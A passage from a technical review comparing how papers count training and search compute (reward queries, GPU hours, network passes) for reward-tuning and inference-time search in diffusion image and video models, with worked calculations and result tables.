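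Var[(1/K) Σᵢ Xᵢ] = (1/K²) · K · Var[X] = Var[X] / K

The proof omits the factor K that comes from adding up K variances. With K = 4, the variance falls to a quarter, rather than the sixteenth that the proof implies. LOOP's contributions are also not quite independent, because each image's reward is part of the other images' baselines.

A rough calculation shows how much variance the leave-one-out baseline adds. Let σ² be the variance of the rewards for one prompt and s² the variance of the gradients they multiply, and suppose the two are uncorrelated. If the mean reward is known exactly and used as the baseline, the estimate from K images has a variance of σ²s²/K. With the leave-one-out baseline, the variance is σ²s²/(K − 1), the same as for K − 1 images with a known mean. Two images are then no better than one image with an accurate running mean. This could explain why K = 2 only matches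 DDPO, a result that Gupta and colleagues call surprising.

Using more prompts also reduces the variance. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) writes the gradient estimate for m prompts with n samples each, as an average of the prompts' averages. If the baseline is equally good throughout, its variance has two parts:

variance = B/m + W/(mn)

B is the variance between prompts, which would remain even with unlimited images per prompt, and W is the variance between images of the same prompt. Quadrupling n shrinks only the W term, while quadrupling m shrinks both terms for the same number of reward queries. For a fixed total number of images, using more prompts therefore reduces the variance at least as much as using more images per prompt.

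The best statistical argument for LOOP is therefore its baseline. If DDPO's running mean lags far behind the model, comparing fresh images with each other can be worth the loss of prompt variety. The small baseline test suggests this, but only an experiment with equal numbers of images could show how large the benefit is.

LOOP also has an advantage in image diversity, which variance doesn't capture. Gupta and colleagues measured diversity on the aesthetic task for four animal prompts, using the average distance between the CLIP vectors of images in a batch. PPO had the lowest diversity on all four. Larger values of K raised both reward and diversity, even though a higher reward often comes with less varied images. Training DDPO for longer would probably not close the diversity gap, since continued optimisation tends to make images more alike. Using more prompts per update might have a different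 effect.

### When prompts are scarce

Gupta and colleagues' choice to count prompts makes sense when prompts are scarce. The thesis also covers search engines and recommender systems, where a user's query corresponds to a prompt and the system learns from a limited log of interactions. An image service that learned from live requests would face a similar limit. Prompts are also hard to obtain if an expert has to write each one or supply a checklist for scoring the images. In these cases, three extra images may be easier to obtain than another prompt.

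An epoch axis doesn't show how many distinct prompts were used. Training returns to the same prompts many times, and DDPO's running mean for each prompt depends on this repetition. DDPO could train for four times as many epochs on the same set without needing new prompts. So DDPO with more epochs is a fair competitor to LOOP even when prompts are scarce, unless each prompt can be used only once.

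Repeating training prompts also carries a risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PromptRL* that image models can memorise the wording of their training prompts and do much worse when a test prompt expresses the same request in another style. Adding prompts may therefore help in ways that increasing K cannot.

In many experiments, prompts are easy to produce. DDPO's aesthetic task used only the names of animals, and *CAST* generates its pool of 1,024 prompts with a program that also writes the questions for checking each image. Compute can limit a run long before the supply of prompts does. Koyluoglu had 37,970 mathematics problems, and even the largest runs used each problem only 0.21 times on average. About half of the problems were so easy or so hard that the untrained model got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong. A group of attempts with identical rewards provides no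 learning signal, so two runs with the same number of prompts can provide very different amounts of signal.

When rewards are hard to obtain, the number of prompts leaves out most of the effort, because LOOP with K = 4 would need four ratings per prompt from human raters. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports the same language-model experiments by number of distinct problems and by amount of computation. When the number of distinct problems was fixed, the largest group tested, 32 answers, gave the lowest test loss. When computation was fixed, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups at high ones.

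## Counting training time: DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO

Wall-clock time is the time a run takes from start to end, including image generation, scoring and weight updates. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2025) used it to compare a new fine-tuning method, also called DiffusionNFT, with the earlier Flow-GRPO, and found the new method 3 to 25 times faster across four tasks. On GenEval, DiffusionNFT scored 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 after more than 5,000. Both methods use only the reward's value, so they are black-box in the looser sense.

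### Training on the path or on the final image

The comparison uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a model with 2.5 billion parameters. It is a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model in which a partly noised image is a simple mixture of a clean image x₀ and noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, which points from the image to the noise. The sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0. It normally adds no fresh noise, so each step has only one possible outcome and a method like DDPO has no useful step probability to train on.

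Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, got around this by adding noise at every step and adjusting the velocity to compensate. In theory, the distribution of arrays at each noise level stays the same, but each step now has a Gaussian probability. Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for every prompt and gives each image an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The update then applies each image's advantage to all of its steps with clipped likelihood ratios, as in DDPO. An optional KL penalty, like DPOK's, keeps the model close to the original.

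This signal is noisy. Zheng and colleagues derived the gradient and found that each update pushes the predicted velocity along the random noise the sampler added at that step, scaled by the advantage. Only the average over many images points towards a higher reward. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *DiffusionART* that the advantage belongs to the whole image, and any one step is only partly responsible for it.

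DiffusionNFT ignores the path. It keeps the finished image and its reward, adds new noise to the image, and trains the network to predict the velocity, much as in ordinary training. The difference is that it also learns from bad images. It first converts each reward into a weight r between 0 and 1, where Z sets the scale:

r = ½ + ½ · clip((R − mean of R) / Z, −1, 1)

The loss is then:

L(θ) = E[ r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖² ]

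v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_θ

Here v_θ is the prediction of the weights in training, v_old is the prediction of the model that generated the images, and β is a setting that controls how strongly the rewards change the model. Wan and colleagues show that, apart from a constant and a scale factor, this loss equals the squared distance between v_θ and a single target:

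target = v_old + ((2r − 1) / β) · (v − v_old)

Suppose β = 1. For the best images, with r = 1, the target is v, as in ordinary training. For an average image, with r = ½, the target is v_old, so training on it doesn't move the model away from v_old. For the worst images, with r = 0, the target is as far from v_old as v is, but in the opposite direction. Zheng and colleagues found that training collapsed almost immediately without the term for bad images.

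DiffusionNFT's loss contains no step probabilities, so the method can generate images with any sampler and doesn't have to store the intermediate arrays. Zheng and colleagues chose a deterministic sampler, which gave better results than one that adds noise. They still computed the loss at each of the 10 noise levels the sampler visited, so re-noising the final image did not by itself reduce the number of training passes. The clearer saving per iteration comes from leaving out classifier-free guidance, which needs a second prediction at every step.

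### From iterations to hours

The two efficiency claims differ because an iteration does not take equally long in both methods:

time ratio = iteration ratio × ratio of time per iteration

The GenEval figures give an iteration ratio of at least 5, but DiffusionNFT's count is for a score of 0.98 and Flow-GRPO's is for 0.95. DiffusionNFT must have passed 0.95 before it reached 0.98, so the ratio at a fixed target of 0.95 is higher. For example, if DiffusionNFT needed 12.5 times fewer iterations and each iteration took half as long, it would be 25 times faster.

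Zheng and colleagues also trained both methods from the same starting point, without guidance. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT | Iteration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.97 after 4,000 | 0.98 after 1,000 | 4 |
| Text in images (OCR) | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 | 6.7 |
| PickScore | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 | 2 |

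DiffusionNFT has the higher score in every row, so these ratios probably understate its lead at a fixed target. They still reflect the difference between the algorithms better than the guided run's 5,000 iterations do.

Wall-clock time also depends on choices that have little to do with the algorithm, such as the number and type of GPUs, the batch size, the image resolution and how well the code runs in parallel. The number of sampling steps has a large effect. Liu and colleagues reached the same final reward more than four times faster by cutting it from 40 to 10 during training. Cutting it further to 5 did not reliably help and sometimes slowed training. The same competing method would therefore look about four times better when timed against the 40-step version than against the 10-step version. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both methods 10 steps.

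GPU hours are the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs, so a method doesn't look faster just because it ran on more of them. But GPU hours still depend on the type of GPU and the quality of the code.

### Steps and GPU hours in later papers

*DiffusionART*, published in October 2026, reports both training steps and GPU hours for video, so a difference in training time can be split into the number of steps and the time per step. For each prompt, the method computes one direction of improvement from all the outputs and their rewards, and applies it to the arrays that the sampler visited. On HunyuanVideo, a model with 13 billion parameters, DiffusionART reached a visual quality score of 5.5 in 24 steps and 63.4 GPU hours. DiffusionNFT took 273 steps and 1,401.4 GPU hours, or 11.4 times as many steps and 22.1 times as many GPU hours. The second ratio is larger because each DiffusionNFT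 step took 1.9 times as much GPU time.

In a second comparison with different reward weights, Wan and colleagues measured what each method needed to reach a motion quality score of 3. They included Flow-GRPO-Fast, a variant of Flow-GRPO that uses less compute. The last two rows are calculated by assuming that every method scored 256 videos per step, as the general settings specify.

| | DiffusionART | DiffusionNFT | Flow-GRPO-Fast |
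|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 19 | 33 | 117 |
| GPU hours | 42.9 | 165.6 | 149.4 |
| GPU hours per step | 2.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Videos scored | 4,864 | 8,448 | 29,952 |

DiffusionART needed the fewest steps, GPU hours and scored videos, but the ranking of the other two methods depends on which of these is counted. Flow-GRPO-Fast needed 3.5 times as many steps as DiffusionNFT, but DiffusionNFT used 11% more GPU hours. DiffusionNFT would be the better choice of the two if the reward is slow or expensive, and the two would be about equally good if it is fast and cheap. DiffusionART and DiffusionNFT differ in GPU time per step, probably in part because of how they get the old model's predictions, v_old. DiffusionART saves them while it generates the videos, whereas DiffusionNFT trains on newly noised arrays and has to run the old model again.

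For images, Wan and colleagues report speedups only in steps. On SD3.5-M, DiffusionART reached Flow-GRPO's step-500 reward in 10.0 times fewer steps on GenEval, 5.2 times fewer on OCR and 9.6 times fewer on PickScore. They describe its efficiency as comparable to DiffusionNFT's, so the large advantage it had on video does not appear with this model.

Neither steps nor GPU hours include the runs needed to find good settings. DiffusionNFT generates images with a slowly updated copy of the weights, and Zheng and colleagues found that training became unstable if the copy followed too closely and very slow if it lagged too far behind. OCR needed a different update schedule from the other tasks. Wan and colleagues applied the GenEval schedule to FLUX.1-dev, a larger image model, without retuning it. DiffusionNFT's rewards fluctuated strongly, and it scored 0.849 on GenEval, compared with 0.968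 for DiffusionART. This is a reason to prefer a method that works without retuning, but it is weak evidence of how fast DiffusionNFT would be with settings chosen for FLUX.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) also measures training in GPU hours. The paper describes many fine-tuning methods as different estimates of the same quantity, the change at each noise level that would raise the expected reward. It argues that a method should use more computation at the noise levels where the estimate matters most. For GenEval, these are the early, noisy steps, which largely determine what appears where in the image. A method redesigned this way scored 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated one-fifth of the GPU hours of TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO that generates several continuations from the same partly denoised image.

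The fivefold figure is an estimate because Lee and colleagues did not have the resources to rerun TempFlow-GRPO on GenEval, so they reconstructed its curve from a plot in the original paper. This is weaker evidence than timing both methods on the same machines. They did run their own baselines on other rewards.

### Starting without guidance

DiffusionNFT's rise from 0.24 to 0.98 on GenEval starts from a model that few people would use. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt:

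guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A guidance scale w above 1 makes the image follow the prompt more closely. SD3.5-M scores 0.63 on GenEval with guidance and 0.24 without it, so guidance would have supplied 0.39 of DiffusionNFT's 0.74 gain without any training. Relative to the guided model, DiffusionNFT gains 0.35 and Flow-GRPO gains 0.32.

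The starting point has an even larger effect on the rate of improvement. DiffusionNFT gained 0.74 in 1,000 iterations, while the guided Flow-GRPO run gained at most 0.064 per 1,000, so DiffusionNFT looks nearly 12 times faster. When both methods start without guidance, the ratio falls to about 4.

These caveats don't invalidate the final score of 0.98. If anything, DiffusionNFT needed a larger improvement to reach it. The trained model also works without guidance, so a 40-step image takes 40 predictions instead of 80. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can teach the model what guidance would otherwise provide.

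For rewards not used in training, however, whether the model got better or worse depends on the baseline. The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues. The Flow-GRPO models use guidance, and the DiffusionNFT models do not.

| Model | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | −0.58 |
| SD3.5-M with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
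| Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO trained on OCR | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT trained on GenEval | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.251 | 0.68 |
| DiffusionNFT trained on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 1.49 |

Training Flow-GRPO on GenEval or OCR changed the other rewards only a little, mostly for the better. Training it on PickScore raised the two other preference scores, which measure something similar, but lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.54. DiffusionNFT trained on GenEval alone beats the unguided model in every column. Compared with the standard guided model, it is better on GenEval, which covers object counts and positions, but worse in every other column. Its score on OCR, which measures lettering, is 0.36 instead of 0.59.

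The model trained on five rewards has no such weakness in these columns, but it took about 1,700 iterations, and each image generated during training took 40 sampling steps instead of 10. The result of 0.98 in 1,000 iterations and the claim of improvement on every benchmark therefore apply to different models, which required different amounts of training.

Protecting other qualities also takes time in Flow-GRPO. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval with and without the KL penalty. ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty and fell to 0.44 without it, but training with the penalty took longer. Comparing the two versions only by the time taken to reach 0.95 on GenEval would therefore favour the one without the penalty.

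### What the iterations cost in reward queries

Each epoch of DiffusionNFT uses 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt, or 1,152 images. Zheng and colleagues define an iteration as one round of generating images, scoring them and training on them, which corresponds to an epoch. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MeanFlowNFT*, a later adaptation for models that need only a few sampling steps, likewise use 48 groups of 24 images per update. On this reading, the GenEval run made:

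1,000 × 48 × 24 = 1,152,000 reward queries

That is 23 times the 50,000 queries in DDPO's aesthetic experiment. The models and tasks differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but they show that a method can train in few hours and still need very many queries. By the same calculation, the unguided Flow-GRPO run made about 4.6 million queries, if its iterations are also full rounds.

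The five-reward model needed more training. Its training stages add up to 1,600 iterations, slightly fewer than the 1,700 reported in the results, and three or four reward functions scored each image. This comes to about 1.8 million images and 6.2 million reward calls.

GenEval's object detectors are fast enough for this many queries. If each query took a hundredth of a second, 1,152,000 queries would take 3.2 hours in sequence. With a simulation that takes 10 seconds per query, they would take 3,200 hours, or more than four months, unless many copies ran in parallel. A slower reward would also change the comparison between the methods. Both score 1,152 images per iteration, so as the reward gets slower, the ratio of their training times approaches the ratio of their iteration counts. On GenEval, with both methods starting from the unguided model, DiffusionNFT's lead would shrink towards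 a factor of about 4, however much faster its other computation is.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Because inference-time search pays again for every output, there is a number of outputs at which it costs as much as fine-tuning:

break-even = training cost / (search cost per output − cost per output after training)

The trust-region search of Schweiger and colleagues makes 400 reward queries per output. A fine-tuned model can produce an image without any. Counted in queries, the break-even point is:

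1,152,000 / 400 = 2,880 outputs

Fine-tuning uses fewer queries than search only for more than about 2,900 outputs. It averages 11,520 queries per output at 100 outputs and about 12 at 100,000.

Counting network passes gives a similar answer, assuming that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass and that DiffusionNFT runs the old model once for each noised array. Each training image then requires 10 passes for generation and the equivalent of 40 for training, or 57.6 million for the whole run. A search over 400 guided 40-step images from SD3.5-M takes 32,000 passes per output, while the fine-tuned model takes 40. Fine-tuning therefore requires less total computation after about 1,800 outputs, or about 7,200 if the search uses 10-step images.

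These figures compare only the resources used and do not establish that searching 400 images and generating one with the fine-tuned model would give equally good results. Schweiger and colleagues tested other generators and rewards, and a search can only find images that the original model can produce. The calculation also assumes that the first training run succeeds. If finding good settings takes five runs of the same length, the break-even point in queries rises to 14,400 outputs.

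Training time can be spread over later outputs only if fine-tuning also works on prompts outside the training set. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Flow-GRPO on 60 types of object and evaluating it on 20 others. GenEval rose from 0.64 to 0.90, close to the result for familiar objects. In another test, they trained the model to draw two to four objects and then asked for five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so the model still failed on about half of the prompts. For requests like these, a user might need to search even after fine-tuning, which would add time to each output and increase the number of outputs needed to break even.

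The reward also has to stay the same. A user who wants small files today and a particular style tomorrow would have to train again for each new reward, whereas a search method can use a different reward for the next image.

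## Counting network passes: searching for better starting noise

Many papers on inference-time search measure compute by counting passes through the denoising network. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this count to compare two ways of using more compute on one image. Adding denoising steps stopped helping after a few dozen, but trying different starting noise kept raising the scores at much higher pass counts.

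### Three search algorithms

Ma and colleagues split a search into two parts. A reward function, which they call a verifier, scores images, and an algorithm proposes the next noise to try. They tested three algorithms.

Random search is best-of-N with N independent arrays of starting noise.

Zero-order search starts from one random array, the pivot, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw N new arrays at a fixed distance λ from the pivot.
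2. Denoise each one into an image and score it.
3. Make the best array the new pivot.

The scores of nearby arrays roughly indicate which direction raises the reward, so the method needs no gradient.

Search over paths changes the noise partway through generation:

1. Draw N starting arrays and denoise them to an intermediate noise level.
2. Make M copies of each array and add fresh noise to every copy, which raises the noise level by Δf.
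3. Denoise all the copies by a larger amount, Δb, so that each round ends with less noise than it began with.
4. Use one more network pass to predict the clean image from each array, score the predictions and keep the best N arrays.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains, then keep the best of the N finished images.

Random and zero-order search only need control of the starting noise, so they are black-box in the strict sense. Search over paths needs access to partly denoised arrays.

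### What the budget leaves out

The budget is the number of passes used for the search plus the number used for the final image. In the ImageNet experiments, where the model generates an image of a given class of object, each candidate gets 50 passes and the winning noise gets 250 for the final image. The reward function therefore scores an image made with fewer passes than the one the user receives. With fewer passes per candidate, scores rose sooner but ended lower, and using more than 50 brought little benefit.

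For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev with 30 passes for each candidate and 30 for the final image. A search budget of 2,880 passes covers 96 candidates. The last 30 passes only regenerate the selected candidate, so a program that saved its candidates could skip them.

This budget doesn't count reward queries. Whether that matters depends on the reward function. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025), the generator took 800 milliseconds per image. Scoring an image took 25 milliseconds with ImageReward and 500 with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Scoring would therefore take about 3% of the total time with ImageReward and 38% with LLaVA-OneVision.

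### Verifier hacking on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues evaluated sets of 50,000 ImageNet images with the inception score and with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and too little variety in a set raises it.

Random search first selected images using the evaluation metrics themselves, FID and inception score, and both improved substantially. This only shows that good starting noise exists, since a user rarely knows how someone will later judge the images. In a more realistic test, the reward was a CLIP or DINO classifier's confidence that the image belonged to the requested class. With more search, the inception score kept rising, but FID eventually got worse. The images became more realistic (higher precision) but covered less of the variety of real images (lower recall).

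The classifier scores one image at a time, so every search moves towards the most typical-looking example of its class. Each selected image may look good, but the selected images look too much alike. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, and it is a form of reward overoptimisation. The loss of variety is a problem for someone generating a dataset, though it may not matter to someone who wants a single picture.

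Zero-order search and search over paths reduced the problem because they stay close to where they start. With a larger step size λ, zero-order search also lost variety, and its FID began to worsen after about 1,000 passes. The two methods' better FID may therefore come partly from optimising the reward less strongly.

### Random search on DrawBench

The DrawBench results below use 2,880 search passes per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model that was not used in the search, rated each image from 0 to 100 on five aspects, and the table gives the average.

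| Reward optimised | Algorithm | Gemini rating | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.29 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 5.79 |
| Aesthetic | Random | 86.04 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 6.38 |
| CLIP score | Random | 86.15 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 5.68 |
| ImageReward | Random | 87.09 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 5.81 |
| ImageReward | Zero-order | 86.22 | 1.50 | 0.73 | 5.79 |
| ImageReward | Paths | 86.33 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 5.76 |
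| All three | Random | 88.18 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 6.06 |

Random search optimised each of the three rewards better than both local methods did, and it also had a higher Gemini rating in each case. These are early results, and later methods such as evolutionary search have beaten random search.

Overoptimisation was mild here. Searching for a high aesthetic score lowered the CLIP score by about 3%, and searching for a high CLIP score lowered the aesthetic score by about 2%. Ma and colleagues point out that search can only select from what the original model produces, so individual images don't degrade as they can when fine-tuning goes too far. The combined reward ranks the candidates on each of the three scores and averages the ranks, which avoids adding scores on different scales. It had the highest Gemini rating, though the gain was uneven. After 64 search iterations, the rating for originality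 rose from 67.58 to 75.38, while internal consistency was still 97.04.

The choice of reward mattered more on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images match their prompts. With 1,920 search passes, optimising ImageReward raised the texture score from 0.629 to 0.736, and optimising the aesthetic score lowered it to 0.583.

Search also worked on a model that had already been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised SDXL's PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and adding 1,280 passes of search raised it to 23.54. PickScore was one of the rewards this search optimised, so a large gain was to be expected.

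### What best-of-N should score

Random search is simple enough that its score can be predicted. Let F(r) be the probability that a single image scores at most r, and f(r) the corresponding density. The best of N images scores at most r only if all N do, so its distribution function is F(r)^N. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this fact to show why reporting the best of several noisy results overstates typical performance. Differentiating F(r)^N gives the density of the maximum, and the expected score follows:

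E[max] = N ∫ r · f(r) · F(r)^(N−1) dr

If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes μ + σ · a_N, where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates a_N up to N = 200. The value for N = 1,000 below comes from numerical integration.

| N | a_N | Gain per extra image (in σ) | Mean percentile of the winner | Passes at 30 per image |
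|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.171 | 90.9 | 300 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.011 | 99.0 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0008 | 99.9 | 30,000 |

Going from 1 image to 10 takes 270 extra passes and gains 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 takes 27,000 and gains only 0.73. For large N, a_N grows roughly like √(2 ln N). The percentile column doesn't depend on the normal distribution. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the winner's mean rank is exactly N/(N + 1) for any distribution without ties, so this rank is useful when reward scales differ.

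The formula fits the random-search results of Riise and colleagues well, although real rewards are not exactly normal and ImageReward values rarely exceed 2. Their generator, Infinity-2B, averaged 0.94 on ImageReward with one image per prompt, 1.41 with the best of 54, 1.48 with the best of 195 and 1.52 with the best of 390. Dividing each gain over 0.94 by a_N gives standard deviations of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20. If the rewards were far from normal, these three values would probably differ more.

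The formula can also convert a difference in score into a difference in the number of passes. On DrawBench, random search with 96 images raised ImageReward by 0.61, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.24. Zero-order search raised it by 0.53 with the same number of passes, a gain that random search should achieve with only about 40 images. The gap of 0.08 therefore means that zero-order search used more than twice as many passes as random search would need for the same score.

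These results all concern the reward that the search optimises. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that when an imperfect reward model selects among a language model's responses, the true quality of the selected response can start to fall once the number of candidates, N, passes a critical value.

### A whole curve from one run

To see how best-of-N improves with N, researchers don't need a separate run for every value. They can generate M images once, sort the rewards so that r(1) ≤ r(2) ≤ … ≤ r(M), and average the maximum over every possible subset of n images:

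best-of-n estimate = Σ from i = n to M of [C(i−1, n−1) / C(M, n)] · r(i)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The image ranked i is the best of a subset when the other n − 1 images all come from the i − 1 images ranked below it, which explains the weight. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6. Of the six possible pairs, the second image is the best in one, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the best-of-2 estimate is (0.9 + 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 1.6) / 6 ≈ 1.32. The estimate is 0.95 for n = 1, 1.48 for n = 3 and 1.6 for n = 4.

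Riise and colleagues estimated their curve by generating 500 images per prompt and drawing ten random subsets of each size. The formula instead averages over all subsets of each size and requires no extra images. The right-hand end of the curve is still uncertain, because at n = M there is only one subset. Drawing the subsets with replacement is worse because the same image can appear twice, which makes the estimate too low on average, as *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) explains in comparing the two approaches.

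OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a variant that can reveal overoptimisation. It sorts the outputs by the reward being optimised but averages a different reward, using the same weights. If the second reward is held out, one batch of images shows whether the held-out score keeps rising with n or starts to fall.

When rewards are noisy, such as ratings by people, the winner may have been selected partly because of a lucky rating. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, therefore warn that reusing the selection scores can overstate the winner's expected reward. Rating the winner again avoids this and adds a reward query but no network passes.

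### The same number of images, different numbers of passes

Best-of-N uses a fixed number of passes per image, so counting images and counting passes rank budgets the same way. In other searches, the number of passes per image varies, so the two counts can rank budgets differently. Riise and colleagues used Infinity-2B, which is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It builds an image at 13 scales, from coarse to fine, with one network pass per scale. Random search with 195 images therefore takes 195 × 13 = 2,535 passes.

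Beam search keeps the three best partial images. At each scale, it tries five continuations of each, completes all 15 images so that the reward function can score them, and again keeps the best three partial images. It reuses the scales it has already settled, so the first round takes 13 passes per image, the second takes 12, and so on:

15 × (13 + 12 + … + 1) = 15 × 91 = 1,365 passes

Beam search also scores 195 images, so it makes as many reward queries as random search but uses 46% fewer network passes. Its ImageReward score was 1.59, compared with 1.48 for random search. If the normal formula still holds for scores this high, random search would need roughly 1,000 images, or 13,000 passes, to match it.

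The saving in computation is probably smaller than 46%, because some passes through the same model can take much more computation than others. Beam search generates the coarsest scale 15 times instead of 195, but both methods generate the finest scale 195 times. Finer scales contain more of the image, so their passes take more computation.

Comparing different models is harder still. Riise and colleagues set their beam search against the random search that Ma and colleagues ran on FLUX.1-dev:

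| | Beam search, Infinity-2B | Random search, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| Network passes | 1,365 | 2,880 |
| Images scored | 195 | 96 |
| Model parameters | 2 billion | 12 billion |

Beam search used less than half as many passes but about twice as many reward queries, so it could be the slower method when the reward function is slow. Riise and colleagues caution that a pass doesn't take the same amount of computation in the two architectures, but they consider the counts useful as an order-of-magnitude guide. The difference in model size suggests that a pass through FLUX.1-dev takes more computation. If so, the advantage of beam search is larger than the difference in pass counts.

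Ma and colleagues also estimated arithmetic operations instead of counting passes when they compared models of different sizes. PixArt-Σ, a much smaller model, got a higher Gemini rating with search than FLUX.1-dev did without it (85.62 to 84.29), using about 9% of the computation. PixArt-Σ would have seemed to use more computation if they had counted passes, because it generated several images and FLUX.1-dev generated one.

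### Equal reward queries: Sampling Demons

*Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2024) compares its method, Demon, with best-of-N twice, at equal numbers of reward queries and at equal running times. Demon searches over the noise that the sampler adds during generation. At each of T steps, it draws K noise arrays, predicts the finished image each would lead to, and scores the predictions. It then blends the arrays, giving positive weights to those that scored above average and negative weights to those below, and uses the blend for the actual step. One image takes about K × T reward queries.

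The prediction can come from a 20-step sampler or from a faster model that predicts the clean image in one step. The table shows LAION aesthetic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on animal prompts. Demon's query counts are calculated from its settings.

| Method | Reward queries | Minutes per image | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | over 800 | over 10 | about 6.5 |
| Demon, 20-step prediction | 256 | 5.0 | 6.72 |
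| Demon, 20-step prediction | 1,024 | 18.7 | 7.39 |
| Demon, one-step prediction | 1,024 | 5.0 | 7.27 |

With equal numbers of queries, Demon with 20-step predictions consistently beat best-of-N. How it compares with Demon's one-step version depends on whether the limit is set in queries or in time. At 1,024 queries, the 20-step version scored slightly higher, although the difference was well within the spread of the results. With five minutes of running time, the one-step version scored clearly higher, because its much faster predictions let it make four times as many queries.

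Yeh and colleagues describe 6.5 as the upper bound for random sampling, but it is only a practical limit. If the scores are roughly normal, doubling N from 800 to 1,600 would still raise the expected best score by about 0.2 standard deviations.

### One symbol, two budgets

Even papers that count network passes can define the budget differently. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (Cao, Tang et al., 2026) studies how to divide a search among the denoising steps of one image. It defines the budget B as the total number of forward passes, which must be at least the number of steps T, and excludes scoring. In its experiments, however, B is the number of search iterations. Each iteration tests four candidates, so a budget of 400 means 1,600 passes. Comparisons within the paper are still fair because every method has the same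 B, but treating its budget of 400 as equal to 400 passes in another paper would undercount its passes by a factor of four. Excluding scoring matters little here because the rewards, brightness and file size, take little compute to calculate.

Their version of best-of-N also differs from the usual one. It runs the first denoising step on N candidates, chooses one based on rough predictions of their final images, and finishes denoising only that one. This takes N + T − 1 passes, while ordinary best-of-N takes N × T. With 100 candidates and 50 steps, that is 149 passes instead of 5,000.

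Cao and colleagues report that their schedule matches an even division of the budget with 20 to 50% fewer passes. The evidence for the 50% figure is weaker for file size on Stable Diffusion than for brightness on EDM, another image generator. On Stable Diffusion, their schedule scored 0.8946 at B = 400 and the even division scored 0.8892 at B = 800, a lead of about one standard error with 20 runs per method. The even division had already scored 0.8833 at B = 400, so doubling its budget barely raised its score, and even a tiny lead corresponds to a large saving in passes. On EDM, their schedule scored 0.9887 with half the budget, compared with 0.9787 for the even division, a lead of more than two standard errors.

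## Counting optimisation steps: evolutionary search

Search methods that improve their candidates in rounds often report the score after a given number of optimisation steps. A step can involve one image or two dozen, so runs with the same number of steps can differ greatly in computation. In their study of evolutionary search, Jajal and colleagues compare methods after equal numbers of steps and at equal running times. They want an alignment method to need only black-box access, support arbitrary objectives and be sample-efficient. Evolutionary algorithms meet the first two requirements because they need only a score for each candidate. Whether they are sample-efficient depends on the unit used to measure efficiency.

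### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

CoSyNE, the most successful algorithm in the study, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of P arrays of starting noise and repeats four operations:

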